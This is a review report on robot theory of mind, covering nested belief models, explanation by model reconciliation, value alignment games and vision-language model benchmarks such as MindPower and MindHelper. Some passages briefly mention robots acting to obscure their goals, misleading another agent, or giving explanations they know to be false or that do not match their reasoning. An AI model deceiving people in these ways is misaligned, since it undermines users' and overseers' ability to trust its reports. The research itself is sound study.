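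Pepper could reason about second-order beliefs in the cube task by using possible worlds. That method represents what someone considers possible, but not how probable they think it is. If Ana is fairly sure, but not certain, that the robot has understood her, the robot needs a probabilistic model to represent her belief.

### Beliefs within beliefs

In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi extended POMDPs, the decision models used in Bayesian theory of mind, to situations with several agents. In their interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), the hidden state includes a model of another agent, along with that agent's beliefs. The models are nested in levels:

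- **Level 0.** The agent has beliefs only about the world. A level-0 robot gives a probability to each possible rule for the shelves.
- **Level 1.** The agent also has beliefs about a level-0 agent. Ana knows the rule and has some idea of which rules the robot still considers possible.
- **Level 2.** The robot has beliefs about the rule and about a level-1 Ana, including what she thinks the robot has learned.

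An interactive state pairs one state of the world with one model of the other agent, for example "the rule is about colour, and Ana thinks I know that". When Ana puts away another dish, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each interactive state. Within each model of Ana, it also runs a level-0 robot's update to work out what she would now expect the robot to have learned.

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, abbreviate the update as

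*b*′(*is*′) = Ω(*o* | *is*′) × Σ<sub>*is*</sub> *b*(*is*) × T(*s*′, *s*) × P(*b*′<sub>H</sub> | *b*<sub>H</sub>, *a*<sub>H</sub>)

Here *b* and *b*′ are the robot's beliefs before and after the update, *is* denotes an interactive state, and *s* is the part of that state that concerns the world. Ω is the probability of the robot's observation *o*, and T is the probability that the world changes from *s* to *s*′. The last term describes how the person's belief *b*<sub>H</sub> changes after their action *a*<sub>H</sub>. To calculate it, the robot must run another update one level down.

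### A learner that models its teacher

Callaghan and colleagues applied this to a card game in which a person teaches a virtual learner a sorting rule. The cards vary in colour, fill, number and shape, with three values of each. The rule is based on one feature and assigns two of its values to bins, for example "red in bin 1, blue in bin 2". Green cards can then go in either bin. The teacher places one card at a time, and after each card the learner comments on what it has learned. When the teacher thinks the learner knows the rule, she tries to end the session. If she is wrong, the session continues.

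The learner's model of the teacher includes two biases:

- **Representativeness heuristic.** People judge how likely something is by its resemblance to what they have in mind. A teacher thinking of red and blue will keep placing red and blue cards, and neglect the cards that would rule out other explanations. If every red card so far was a diamond and every blue one an oval, the learner can't tell whether colour or shape matters. A red oval in bin 1 would settle it.
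- **Confirmation bias.** People look for evidence that fits what they already believe. The teacher will expect the learner's remarks to be about red and blue, and a remark about diamonds won't fit her expectations.

The learner detects these biases by comparing several models of the teacher that differ in how strong the biases are. It shifts probability towards the models that correctly predict the teacher's next card.

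Normally the learner makes a "confidence statement" about the part of the rule it would gain most from clarifying. It begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how certain the learner is. If the teacher seems to overestimate or underestimate what the learner knows by more than a set amount, the learner adds an "understanding statement". For example, the learner might tell her that she seems to be teaching a rule about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill.

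The learner's model of the human is adaptive at level (b) because the learner revises its estimate of how biased this particular teacher is. However, the learner can detect only the two biases its designers described.

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people for an in-person study and analysed data from 30. Each participant taught three learners on a computer. One learner used the second-order model. The other two tracked only the rule, so they couldn't make understanding statements. To keep the amount of feedback similar, the researchers let both make two confidence statements at a time. One of these two did so whenever the second-order model would have made two statements, and the other did so at random. The study had no first-order learner because the teacher already knows the rule, so modelling her beliefs about it would add nothing.

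The main measure was how informative each card was, relative to the best card the teacher could have placed at that point. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations of the difference between two learners, calculated from the reported *t* values. All significant differences favour the second-order learner.

| Measure | Second-order learner against the one with matched timing | Second-order learner against the one with random timing |
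|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of the card after one statement | Not significant | 0.70 |
| Informativeness of the card after two statements | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Number of cards before the session ended | 0.38 | Not significant |
| Rated usefulness of the feedback | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Length of the session | Not significant | Not significant |
| Confidence that the learner was learning | Not significant | Not significant |

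Both the timing and the content of the feedback mattered. People placed better cards after a single statement from either learner that used the second-order model's timing than after one from the learner with random timing. After two statements, they placed better cards only if one of the two was an understanding statement. The reduction in the number of cards is less certain, because the test across all three learners was not significant (*p* ≈ 0.08).

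Many participants said the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart. Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people taught the second-order learner better without necessarily being aware of it, and think the lack of other differences is partly due to the task being simple. They also didn't check whether the teachers really had the biases the learner attributed to them.

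### Finding the smallest explanation

Ana may also misjudge a robot that is doing the right thing. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University developed model reconciliation for such cases. The robot looks for the smallest explanation that brings Ana's model of the robot close enough to the robot's own model for the plan to make sense to her.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm before driving. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know that Fetch has to tuck in its arm will think this step is a waste of time, and might leave it out and make the robot fall over. The robot needs to explain only that driving requires a tucked arm.

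In the notation of *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), M<sup>R</sup> is the robot's own model, which covers its situation, its goals, and what its actions require, achieve and cost. M<sup>R</sup><sub>h</sub> is what the person takes that model to be. An explanation is a set of corrections to M<sup>R</sup><sub>h</sub> after which the robot's best plan is also the best plan in the person's corrected model. The robot searches for the smallest such set:

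1. It starts with the person's model and checks whether its own plan is already the best one there.
2. If not, it tries each correction that would bring the person's model one step closer to its own.
3. If no single correction is enough, it tries combinations of two, then three, and so on.

The shortest explanation may stop working once the person learns more about the robot. Fetch must also lower its torso before driving, and tucking in the arm does this automatically. If the person later learns only that the torso has to be low, they will expect a separate step for it, and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues define a second kind of explanation that remains valid whatever else the person learns about the robot, which for Fetch takes two corrections instead of one.

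In block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten ways, the shortest explanations contained two or three corrections. In a separate test, searching for the shortest explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models had three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours when they had ten.

Model reconciliation assumes that the robot already has the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) examined how people respond in a mock search-and-rescue task. The 27 participants saw a map that might be out of date and a route the robot had chosen, and judged whether the route was the best one. They could give up a few points for an explanation that corrected their map. Those who asked for one usually judged correctly. But about a third of the time, people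 asked for an explanation even when the route was already the best on their own map. Although the scoring encouraged caution, the researchers also saw this as a sign that people are not perfect planners.

A robot can choose a plan that the person will expect instead of explaining itself. In the same task, the robot's best plans had a plan cost of about 5.5 units and needed 2.5 corrections, while plans that needed no explanation had a plan cost of about 16. Even when explaining is more efficient, there may be several shortest explanations, and people value them differently, as *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out. The robot would need to know more than the person's beliefs to choose between these explanations.

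### Letting the person correct the robot

A person who disagrees with a robot is sometimes right. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, adapted the method for a wheelchair with a robot arm, used by people with severe motor impairments. Their robot doesn't need a complete model of the user. It waits for a question such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", which shows what the user expected. A language model then compares the question with the robot's records in four steps:

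1. Does the robot know this kind of object? If not, it explains that it doesn't.
2. Is the action available now? If so, the robot replies that it can do it.
3. Has the robot located the object in the current scene? If not, it explains that it can't find it.
4. Is something else preventing the action? If so, the robot names the unmet condition. Otherwise it explains that it has not been trained to do this.

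The user can then contradict the explanation. If the robot has recorded the microwave as closed and the user objects that it is open, the robot changes its record. If the user insists that an object missing from the record is there, the robot looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. If the search still fails, the robot adds the object because the user said so. Accepting corrections is useful when the robot's perception has failed, but it lets a mistaken user put errors into the record.

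Besch and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 40 prepared situations. It correctly explained why an object was missing from the robot's records in all cases, named the right unmet condition in 79%, and gave correct suggestions for finding an object in 78%. Many of the errors about conditions came from the robot's internal names. The kitchen cabinet, for instance, was stored under its product name, which the language model sometimes interpreted as an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92%. A model that received the camera image and the question, but not the robot's records, did considerably worse.

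The researchers have not yet run a user study. Their method also depends on the user noticing that something is wrong. Ana left the kitchen thinking the lesson had gone well, so she would not have asked anything.

### Explaining before anyone asks

In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020) had a robot decide when to give a person explanations as the two made apple juice together in a video game. The robot planned the fastest division of the work and inferred the person's plan from their movements. If the person's plan probably differed from its own, the robot explained what each of them should be doing and showed pictures of what the next action would achieve. The robot treated its own plan as correct, so any difference counted as the person's mistake. If the person carried on anyway, the robot made a new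 plan around what they were doing.

Gao and colleagues analysed 27 of the 29 people they recruited. Ten received explanations based on this model, ten received one whenever they had done nothing for 9.3 seconds, and seven received none. People given model-based explanations made their first batch of juice faster than people given none (*p* = .044), but the overall difference between the three groups was not significant (*p* = .152). There was no difference for the second batch, probably because everyone had learned the task by then. The researchers excluded two people who had received no explanations and got completely lost, which probably made the benefit look smaller than it was. Participants also rated the robot with model-based explanations as more helpful than either alternative.

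Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, studied a game in which the robots also have to learn what the human values. A human commander directs three robot scouts looking for a safe route across an unknown map. Only the commander knows how much weight to give four goals: saving time, investigating bombs, exploring and collecting resources. In each round, every scout proposes a move, and the commander accepts or rejects it.

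The scouts interpret this feedback at two levels. At the first, they assume that the commander tends to accept proposals that serve the important goals. At the second, they assume that the commander knows how they learn and chooses feedback that will teach them the right weights. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had earlier proposed this kind of reasoning, in which the person teaches with the robot's learning in mind and the robot interprets the person accordingly. Yuan and colleagues express it as

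P(feedback) ∝ exp(−β × ‖θ<sub>new</sub> − θ\*‖²)

where θ\* stands for the true weights, θ<sub>new</sub> for the weights the scouts would infer from that feedback using the first level alone, and β for how consistently the commander picks the best feedback. The answers that the commander could have given but didn't are therefore also evidence.

The study compared three groups of 45 people, who received proposals with no explanation, a brief explanation, or a full explanation of benefits and drawbacks. At the end of the game, the rank correlation (where 1 means the same order of importance) between the scouts' estimate and the true weights was about 0.2 with no explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. But people who received full explanations were better at judging the scouts' current estimate of the weights.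 Brief explanations improved these judgments only by the end of the game. Trust in the scouts did not differ between the groups.

The extra detail helped people understand the scouts but did not help them give better feedback. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy with the rest of the game to use the detail, or that it could make little difference when they could only answer yes or no to each proposal. All three groups played with the same learning algorithm, so the experiment tested the explanations and not the scouts' second level of reasoning.

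### Do the explanations match the robot's reasoning?

Robots can give explanations that sound sensible but have little to do with why the robot acted. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that researchers rarely check for this. They assessed eight studies, including that of Yuan and colleagues, against seven criteria from explainable AI, the field that aims to make AI systems understandable. None of the studies met the criteria of fidelity, which requires an explanation to reflect the process that produced the decision, or coverage, which requires the system to be able to explain every relevant case.

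Bauer and colleagues applied some of the criteria crudely. For example, they counted a study as having tested robustness to small input changes if it had at least 100 participants, although the number of participants has no bearing on robustness. Their point about fidelity is more convincing. Yuan and colleagues filled in sentence templates with the scouts' actual estimates, which makes a mismatch between explanation and estimate less likely, but they didn't test for one. Besch and colleagues came closer to such a test by comparing each explanation with the answer the robot should have given based on its records. In model reconciliation, the search only allows corrections that are true of the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this restriction, a robot could give explanations that it knows to be false.

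### What another level costs

Each additional level multiplies the number of beliefs to consider. Suppose the mug is either on the table or in the dishwasher, and the robot expresses probabilities in steps of 0.1. It can then have 11 different beliefs about where the mug is. Ana can assign probabilities to those 11 beliefs in 184,756 ways, and the robot can assign probabilities to Ana's possible beliefs in more than 10<sup>46</sup> ways. Planning is harder still, because the robot has to consider how each of its actions might change these beliefs.

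Second-order systems therefore take shortcuts. Callaghan and colleagues consider only a limited set of teacher models and use the I-POMDP to track beliefs without solving it for the best long-term plan. Yuan and colleagues stop after one additional level, which they consider about as much as people can manage. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use 100 samples to approximate what a person thinks the robot believes. In simulations without human participants, their method inferred the person's preferences better than three alternatives. But agreement about what the robot believed did not guarantee that the robot had learned what the person wanted. The most rational simulated people reached that agreement soonest, but the robot learned their preferences less well than those of slightly less rational people, perhaps because the most rational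 people's actions were less instructive.

Most designers model only first-order beliefs, which are easier to compute and more directly evident from a person's actions. When Ana walks to the table, the robot can infer a good deal about where she thinks the mug is, but little about where she thinks the robot believes it is. Many tasks also don't require second-order beliefs. If Ana and the robot are clearing a table together and she can see everything it does, a robot that knows what she believes about the dishes will rarely need to know what she believes about the robot.

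## Do vision-language models give robots a theory of mind?

Most of the robots described so far could attribute only goals that a designer had listed, so they couldn't work out that Ana had put her mug on a pile of bills to stop them blowing about. A vision-language model is a neural network trained on very large numbers of images and texts together. Its training data probably includes examples of people weighing down papers, so it may suggest this goal even though no designer thought of it.

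The robot passes the model a video or a series of still frames, along with written instructions. The model returns text describing what happened, what the person seems to believe and want, and what the robot should do about it. It gives the robot's actions as a list of steps, such as "open the dishwasher", which other software turns into movements. One model therefore does everything from interpreting the video or images to planning, whereas Kolb and colleagues used a language model only to choose which mistaken beliefs to mention.

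Someone who credits the model with a theory of mind could be making any of three claims:

1. It answers questions about minds correctly.
2. Its statements about a person's beliefs cause its actions.
3. It acts well with a real person over time.

One can be true without the others. A model may write that Ana thinks the mug is on the table and then have the robot wipe the table. Or the robot may bring her the mug only because it always fetches whatever someone moved last.

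### Answering questions about minds

Text-only language models came first, and researchers tested them with psychologists' stories. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 forty newly written false-belief tasks, and it solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman altered such stories so that the character no longer had a false belief. The equivalent in Ana's kitchen would be giving the dishwasher a glass door. GPT-3.5 often passed the original stories but missed the change in the altered ones.

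Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran a similar test with robots. A robot that wants people to understand it could ask a language model how an observer would see its planned behaviour. The researchers asked about four kinds of behaviour:

- **Explicable:** the robot does what the observer expects, given its goal.
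- **Legible:** the robot's first steps reveal which goal it has.
- **Predictable:** its first steps reveal how it will carry on.
- **Obfuscatory:** its steps leave the observer unsure which of several goals it has.

They wrote 20 situations, one for each behaviour in each of five settings, such as a search-and-rescue mission. The September 2023 version of GPT-4 read a description of each situation and answered yes or no. A hundred people, 20 per setting, answered the same questions. Their average accuracy ranged from 69% to 74% across settings, and GPT-4's answers were statistically closer to theirs than to the official solutions. With 20 situations, however, the test could detect only large differences.

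The official answers are also open to question. Only 30% of people gave the official answer on the explicability of the Fetch robot's behaviour. Since the question was how a human observer would see the robot, the other 70% may be a better guide than the official answer.

Verma and colleagues then made small changes to the descriptions. When they added an irrelevant detail, such as a label on the robot, GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four behaviours. When they added that the observer could not see the robot, GPT-4 gave the right answer, "can't say", in only one of the 20 situations. In a third test, they asked GPT-4 each question ten times, and its answers switched between yes and no. The published example of this uses the most random output setting, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-4 normally behaves.

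Twenty new participants watched videos of a physical Fetch robot picking up a block and stepping to the left, rather than reading the altered descriptions. Ninety percent judged this behavior legible, and 85% still did when the robot wore a label too small to read. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% correctly chose "can't say". GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, answered correctly for the original video. It answered the legibility question incorrectly for the blurred one, even though its output stated that it could not see the robot acting.

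Later models are harder to mislead. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) examined models trained to work through a problem before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case the models had seen the originals in training. The reasoning models handled changes to the wording and tasks consistently better. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to a more reliable search for the right answer rather than a new way of reasoning about minds, though a robot's user would care more about the reliability than its source. But the tests used only text stories, not the 20 robot situations, so they don't show how newer models would do on those.

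Reliability also depends on how the model receives the question. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, gave GPT-5.4 five sets of theory-of-mind questions as text. When it answered directly, its scores ranged from 48.7% to 86.9% and averaged 72.6%. A common mistake, which they call perspective leakage, is that a model that has read the whole story answers from what it knows instead of what the character knows. This is much the same as the quarantine failure in robots that simulate people.

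The proposed remedy goes through the story event by event, records what each character could observe and therefore believes, and checks every possible answer against that record. With this method, Claude Opus averaged 95.9%, and the much smaller Qwen3-14B rose from 45.9% to 95.0%. Much of this performance is due to the method, which includes hand-written rules such as "only observed changes update a person's beliefs". Leonardo's second belief set followed a similar rule in 2009. The results show that a language model combined with an explicit record of beliefs can answer these questions very well, but the tests involved no camera or robot.

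### From a video to a plan of action

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MindPower*, published in November 2025, asked models to act on what they inferred. They staged 590 scenes in two household simulators, with 16 characters that included two children and a wheelchair user. GPT-4o wrote the first drafts of the stories, and five people removed the implausible ones. There are two tasks:

- **False-belief correction (390 scenes).** Someone puts an object down and leaves, another person moves it, and the first comes back to look for it. The robot should help the person find it.
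- **Implicit goal inference and completion (200 scenes).** The robot has to work out an unstated goal and help with it. If someone puts a carrot on a cutting board and then starts searching, they probably want a knife. If the lights go out while someone is reading and they start walking around, they may be looking for a candle.

The model's output has six layers. One of the examples in its instructions is almost identical to the story of Ana's mug. With her in the role of the person who returns, it runs as follows:

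| Layer | Output |
|---|---|
| Perception | Ana put a mug on the table and left. Someone moved it to the dishwasher. Ana is back and looking around. |
| Belief | Ana is looking for the mug and thinks it is on the table. It is in the dishwasher. |
| Desire | I want to help Ana find the mug. |
| Intention | Take the mug out of the dishwasher and hand it to her. |
| Decision | Correct her false belief by giving her the mug. |
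| Action | walk(dishwasher), open(dishwasher), pick(mug), close(dishwasher), walk(Ana), give(mug, Ana) |

The desire and intention are the robot's own. The instructions require the desire to be "to help the current human" in every case, so this layer can't represent uncertainty about whether Ana wants help.

Zhang and colleagues trained their own model, starting from the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It first learned to imitate reference answers written by people. It then produced eight answers at a time to the same scene, and the training made those with above-average rewards more likely. To calculate the reward, another language model breaks each answer down into elementary steps, labelled as belonging to the robot or the human, and a program compares them with the reference:

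*R*<sub>Mind</sub> = 0.2 *R*<sub>atomic</sub> + 0.3 *R*<sub>local</sub> + 0.5 *R*<sub>global</sub>

*R*<sub>atomic</sub> measures how many single steps match, *R*<sub>local</sub> measures how many pairs of neighbouring steps match, and *R*<sub>global</sub> measures the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both. An answer gets one more point if it has all six layers in order.

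In an invented example, the reference is to walk to the dishwasher, open it, pick up the mug, walk to Ana and give it to her. The model gets the first three steps right, then puts the mug on the table. If each measure is the share of the reference that the model reproduced, the values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, and the reward is only 0.57 even though Ana would find her mug where she expected it. The robot would get no reward for just telling her where the mug was.

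The researchers trained on 80% of the scenes and tested on the rest. Nine trained people did the same task. The belief and decision scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and measure how similar the text is in meaning to the reference. The last column gives the percentage of the reference actions that appeared in the answer.

| | Belief | Decision | Actions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8 | 56.7 | 26.3% |
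| *MindPower* model, imitation and reward | 46.5 | 47.1 | 15.4% |
| *MindPower* model, imitation only | 42.5 | 43.8 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 34.4 | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.6 | 34.6 | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 33.9 | 2.5% |
| Video-R1 | 34.6 | 30.3 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 28.4 | 26.6 | 0.2% |

People know how to fetch a mug, so their score of only 26% shows that the measure counts many sensible answers as wrong. Several models scored zero on actions because they used commands, such as "scan", that the simulator doesn't have. The trained model was trained on hundreds of scenes with the right vocabulary, whereas GPT-4o was given only instructions and examples, so part of the gap between them reflects familiarity with the format.

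However, some of the mistakes were real misunderstandings. The models often based their predictions on the room instead of the person's behaviour. In a kitchen, they predicted cleaning when someone was searching for an object that another person had taken. When a man in a wheelchair couldn't reach a cup, GPT-4o predicted that he wanted to open the refrigerator, and the untrained Qwen model predicted that he was hungry.

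### Helping only when someone needs it

In *MindPower*, the model sees the complete video before it answers, and the simulator never carries out its plan. A household robot has to decide while things are still happening, and most of the time it should do nothing. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team first released in June 2026, turns the scenes into a closed loop. The robot receives one short stretch of observation at a time and responds with either an action or "none". The simulator carries out the action, and the robot observes the result.

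In *MindHelper*, as in Favier and colleagues' planner, a false belief alone is not a reason for the robot to act. The robot should stay silent until Ana is searching the table and can't get on with making coffee. Favier and colleagues' planner, however, looks ahead and can warn her before she makes the useless trip. Waiting until she is stuck means fewer interruptions, but it would be a bad rule if her mistake were dangerous.

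The researchers built MindClaw, a system for this task. It keeps one table of where objects are and another of where each person thinks the objects are. After each observation, a component called the trigger chooses whether to update a table, reason about the person's mental state, plan an action, or stop. The trigger applies rules that a language model drew from earlier successes and failures, and passes unclear cases to a language model.

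| | Helped in time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Video-R1 | 12.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| OneThinker | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The abstract gives MindClaw's first figure as 36.6%. The most common error was doing nothing. OneThinker stayed silent in every episode and Qwen3-VL-8B in 98.9% of them, so both got almost perfect scores for silence. The paper also reports the average of the first two columns, but a robot that never acts would average 50%, and GPT-5.4 averaged 55%. When the models did step in, they usually chose the wrong actions. Even MindClaw completed the task far less often than it recognised the right moment to step in.

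GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the newest models tested without extra structure, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The scores are for models from the first half of 2026, so they don't show whether the best models at the end of the year can do the task. All the scores come from simulation.

The extra structure seems to matter more than the size of the model behind it. GPT-5.5, used as the trigger, chose the right operation 89.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Most of those decisions were to do nothing, and excluding them lowers the figures to 64.1% and 60.5%.

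### Do the stated beliefs cause the actions?

A vision-language model can write down a belief and then an action without the belief having led to the action. *MindPower*'s reward compares both with the reference but doesn't test whether one led to the other. *MindPower* also notes that the model can misread the start of a scene and still act correctly, as long as it identifies where the object ended up. A robot can therefore fetch Ana's mug using only the mug's location, whatever the model wrote about her beliefs. Some researchers argue that a robot that can predict a person's next action needs no mental states.

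*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares what models can report with what they do. In a simulated house, two or more AI agents have to complete a job together, but each can enter only certain rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. One agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in while another has to put it there. At the end, the researchers ask each agent what the others know. They kept only tasks that the agents could solve when each had all the information, so failures are unlikely to come from trouble moving around or handling objects.

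On the harder half of the tasks, seven leading models answered an average of 45% of the questions about knowledge correctly, but none succeeded in all three attempts at any task. Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions correctly and completed 6.7% of its attempts. The researchers examined 40 failures and found that the agents mishandled information in 37 of them. In one case, an agent named the right cabinet only after its partners had put the object in the wrong one and used up their messages.

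However, the gap depends on the choice of tasks. Juneja and colleagues had a program generate the tasks from examples, and for the harder set, 90% of the examples were tasks that models had already failed. On the standard set, where the share was 80%, the same seven models completed about 19% of attempts and answered about 19% of the questions correctly. Gemini-Flash did better at acting (42.5%) than at answering (27.5%). The study shows that a model can answer well and still act badly, but not that models can generally infer more about their partners than they can act on.

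Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested whether telling models to consider their partner's beliefs would change how they behave. In a virtual room, one agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward and has to help or mislead another through movement, gaze, facial expressions and speech. In half the trials, the instructions told it to take the other agent's beliefs into account. Across 11 open vision-language models, these instructions did not reliably change behaviour in the expected way. The models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading models. The team's own system, which has a hand-built module for beliefs, succeeded in every condition. The researchers did not test people.

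A more direct way to look for a cause is to change the belief and see what happens. A survey in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers located patterns of activity in language models that correspond to a character's beliefs. Altering these patterns changed the models' answers to questions about beliefs. This is good evidence that the representations affect answers, but it doesn't extend to a robot's actions.

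Two comparisons bear more directly on actions. In *MindPower*, when GPT-4o gave only a decision and actions, without the four layers before them, the share of matching actions fell from 2.9% to 0.8%, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning in place of the layers gave 0.9%. Writing down beliefs and intentions may therefore have helped, though all three figures are close to zero. In *MindHelper*, removing the table of beliefs cut MindClaw's completed tasks from 14.4% to zero, and the trigger failed to call for an action in 76% of the cases that needed one. But the rest of MindClaw was built around that table, so removing it may have broken more than the robot's knowledge of beliefs. A cleaner test would change only one entry, so that the table records Ana as believing the mug is in the dishwasher. If the table works as intended, the robot should then stay where it is.

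Designers can also build the connection into the software. In Mangalindan and colleagues' system, a module based on a language model estimates the probability that the person is working towards each target, and passes these estimates to the planner and to a module that handles conversation. The robot's plans therefore use the estimates, although these can still be wrong.

### With a real person, over time

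Few of these tests involved a person who could react to the robot. The characters in *MindPower* and *MindHelper* are simulated, the partners in *EnactToM* are other AI models, and the participants in Verma and colleagues' video study only watched. Mangalindan and colleagues' pilot study came closest, with five graduate students building structures alongside a robot arm, but it covered only one kind of task.

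Other researchers have put vision-language models on physical robots that help without a request. *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (2026) describes a robot at a table that waits until a person has finished moving an object, infers the goal from what changed, and acts. The researchers tested it on real hardware, so the model's plans had to work with real objects. Success at this task would show that the robot can help at one moment, but not whether it would suit the same person for weeks.

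A robot that works with someone for weeks has to connect what it sees now with what it has seen before. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) divides unrequested help into three problems: finding the goals behind a stream of actions, anticipating what the person will need, and planning around that need. It concludes that no single method solves all three. MindClaw's table, for example, records where Ana thinks her mug is but cannot record her habit of taking a clean one for her second coffee, so the robot might fetch the dirty mug from the dishwasher while she is looking for a clean one.

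Without retraining, a vision-language model doesn't learn such habits by itself. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (October 2026) adds a memory of how a particular user has acted and received help over several days. The model consults this memory before it predicts what to do, because the same gesture can call for different help from one person to the next. Ana's robot could then look up what she did on earlier mornings and leave the dishwasher closed.

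## Which functions did reviews find missing from these architectures?

A robot can track what a person believes and still be of little use if it never looks for missing evidence and helps only when asked. In 2019, Bianco and Ognibene checked seven architectures for four functions that they thought a theory of mind should support:

- **False beliefs.** The robot keeps track of what a person believes, including when the person is wrong.
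- **Proactivity.** The robot anticipates what a person will do, and prepares or acts first.
- **Active perception.** The robot searches for clues that would explain a person's behaviour, instead of relying on whatever its sensors happen to pick up.
- **Learning.** The robot learns about people differently from how it learns about objects. If Ana opens three cupboards before she finds her mug, a robot that learns only from movements may conclude that fetching a mug involves opening three cupboards. A robot that knows she was searching can ignore the first two.

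Two of the seven architectures have not appeared earlier in this report. ToMnet is a neural network that predicts what simulated agents will do from their past movements. BASSIS (biomimetic architecture for situated social intelligence systems) comes from *The Coordinating Role of Language in Real-Time Multi-Modal Learning of Cooperative Tasks* (Petit, Lallee and colleagues, 2013).

| Architecture | False beliefs | Proactivity | Active perception | Learning |
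|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASSIS (Petit and colleagues) | No | No | No | No |
| Görür and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Devin and Alami | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lemaignan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ToMnet | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vanderelst and Winfield | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| HAMMER (Demiris and Khadhouri) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **6** | **2** | **0** | **4** |

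BASSIS scores zero, although it let a robot learn a shared plan while working with someone, which few of the other architectures could do. The person explains the plan aloud, and the two can renegotiate it as they go. If the plan contains an action the robot doesn't know, the person demonstrates it for the robot to imitate or physically guides the robot's arm through it. The NAO, a small humanoid, learned to clear a table with a partner this way. The same system then ran on another humanoid, the iCub, which helped hide a toy under a box.

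Ana could teach such a robot a plan in which it opens the dishwasher, she puts the mug in, and it closes the door. The plan includes her part, so learning it also changes what the robot expects her to do. But the robot has no record of what she knows. If it closes the door while she is out of the room, it can't work out that she still thinks the door is open.

### Does the table agree with its own text?

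Only four of the six architectures credited with handling false beliefs should count. Bianco and Ognibene write that HAMMER is limited to understanding intentions, which fits its design, and Vanderelst and Winfield's robot didn't model beliefs either.

A deeper problem with the learning column is that Bianco and Ognibene apply its criterion inconsistently. They ask whether a robot uses its understanding of mental states to learn, which is a narrow but clear standard. BASSIS gets no credit because it has no such understanding, and they deny ToMnet credit on similar grounds, because its method could just as well learn how objects move. Yet they credit Devin and Alami's robot for estimating and keeping track of its partner's mental states, even though it does so by fixed rules. They also credit HAMMER and Vanderelst and Winfield's robot for simulating people, although the latter learned nothing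 in its experiments. Görür and colleagues have the best claim to credit, since they meant their robot to learn which kinds of help a person accepts, but they tested only its estimates of the person's state.

At most, then, the column shows which architectures treat people differently from objects. It doesn't show how many could revise their human model.

The number of architectures counted as proactive depends on the definition. According to the text, only Lemaignan and colleagues discuss proactive behaviour, though HAMMER may also qualify because its hypotheses direct its attention. Directing attention is different from helping before being asked, which two other robots do without being counted as proactive. Devin and Alami's robot tells Ana about the coffee machine, and Vanderelst and Winfield's blocks its companion's path to danger. In their companion paper, however, Bianco and Ognibene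 call the robot of Milliez and colleagues proactive because it tells a partner something important that the partner had missed. By that standard, at least three of the seven architectures are proactive.

The zero for active perception is the best supported. Lemaignan and colleagues assume nearly perfect perception and objects known in advance, and ToMnet receives complete observations of every agent's actions. Görür and colleagues fed their model ready-made signal sequences. HAMMER selects what to attend to, favouring its leading hypotheses, but cannot deal with things that are hidden or out of view. Devin and Alami's robot can learn a hidden fact only through dialogue or by seeing an action that implies it. It might deserve partial credit if asking Ana a question counts as active perception.

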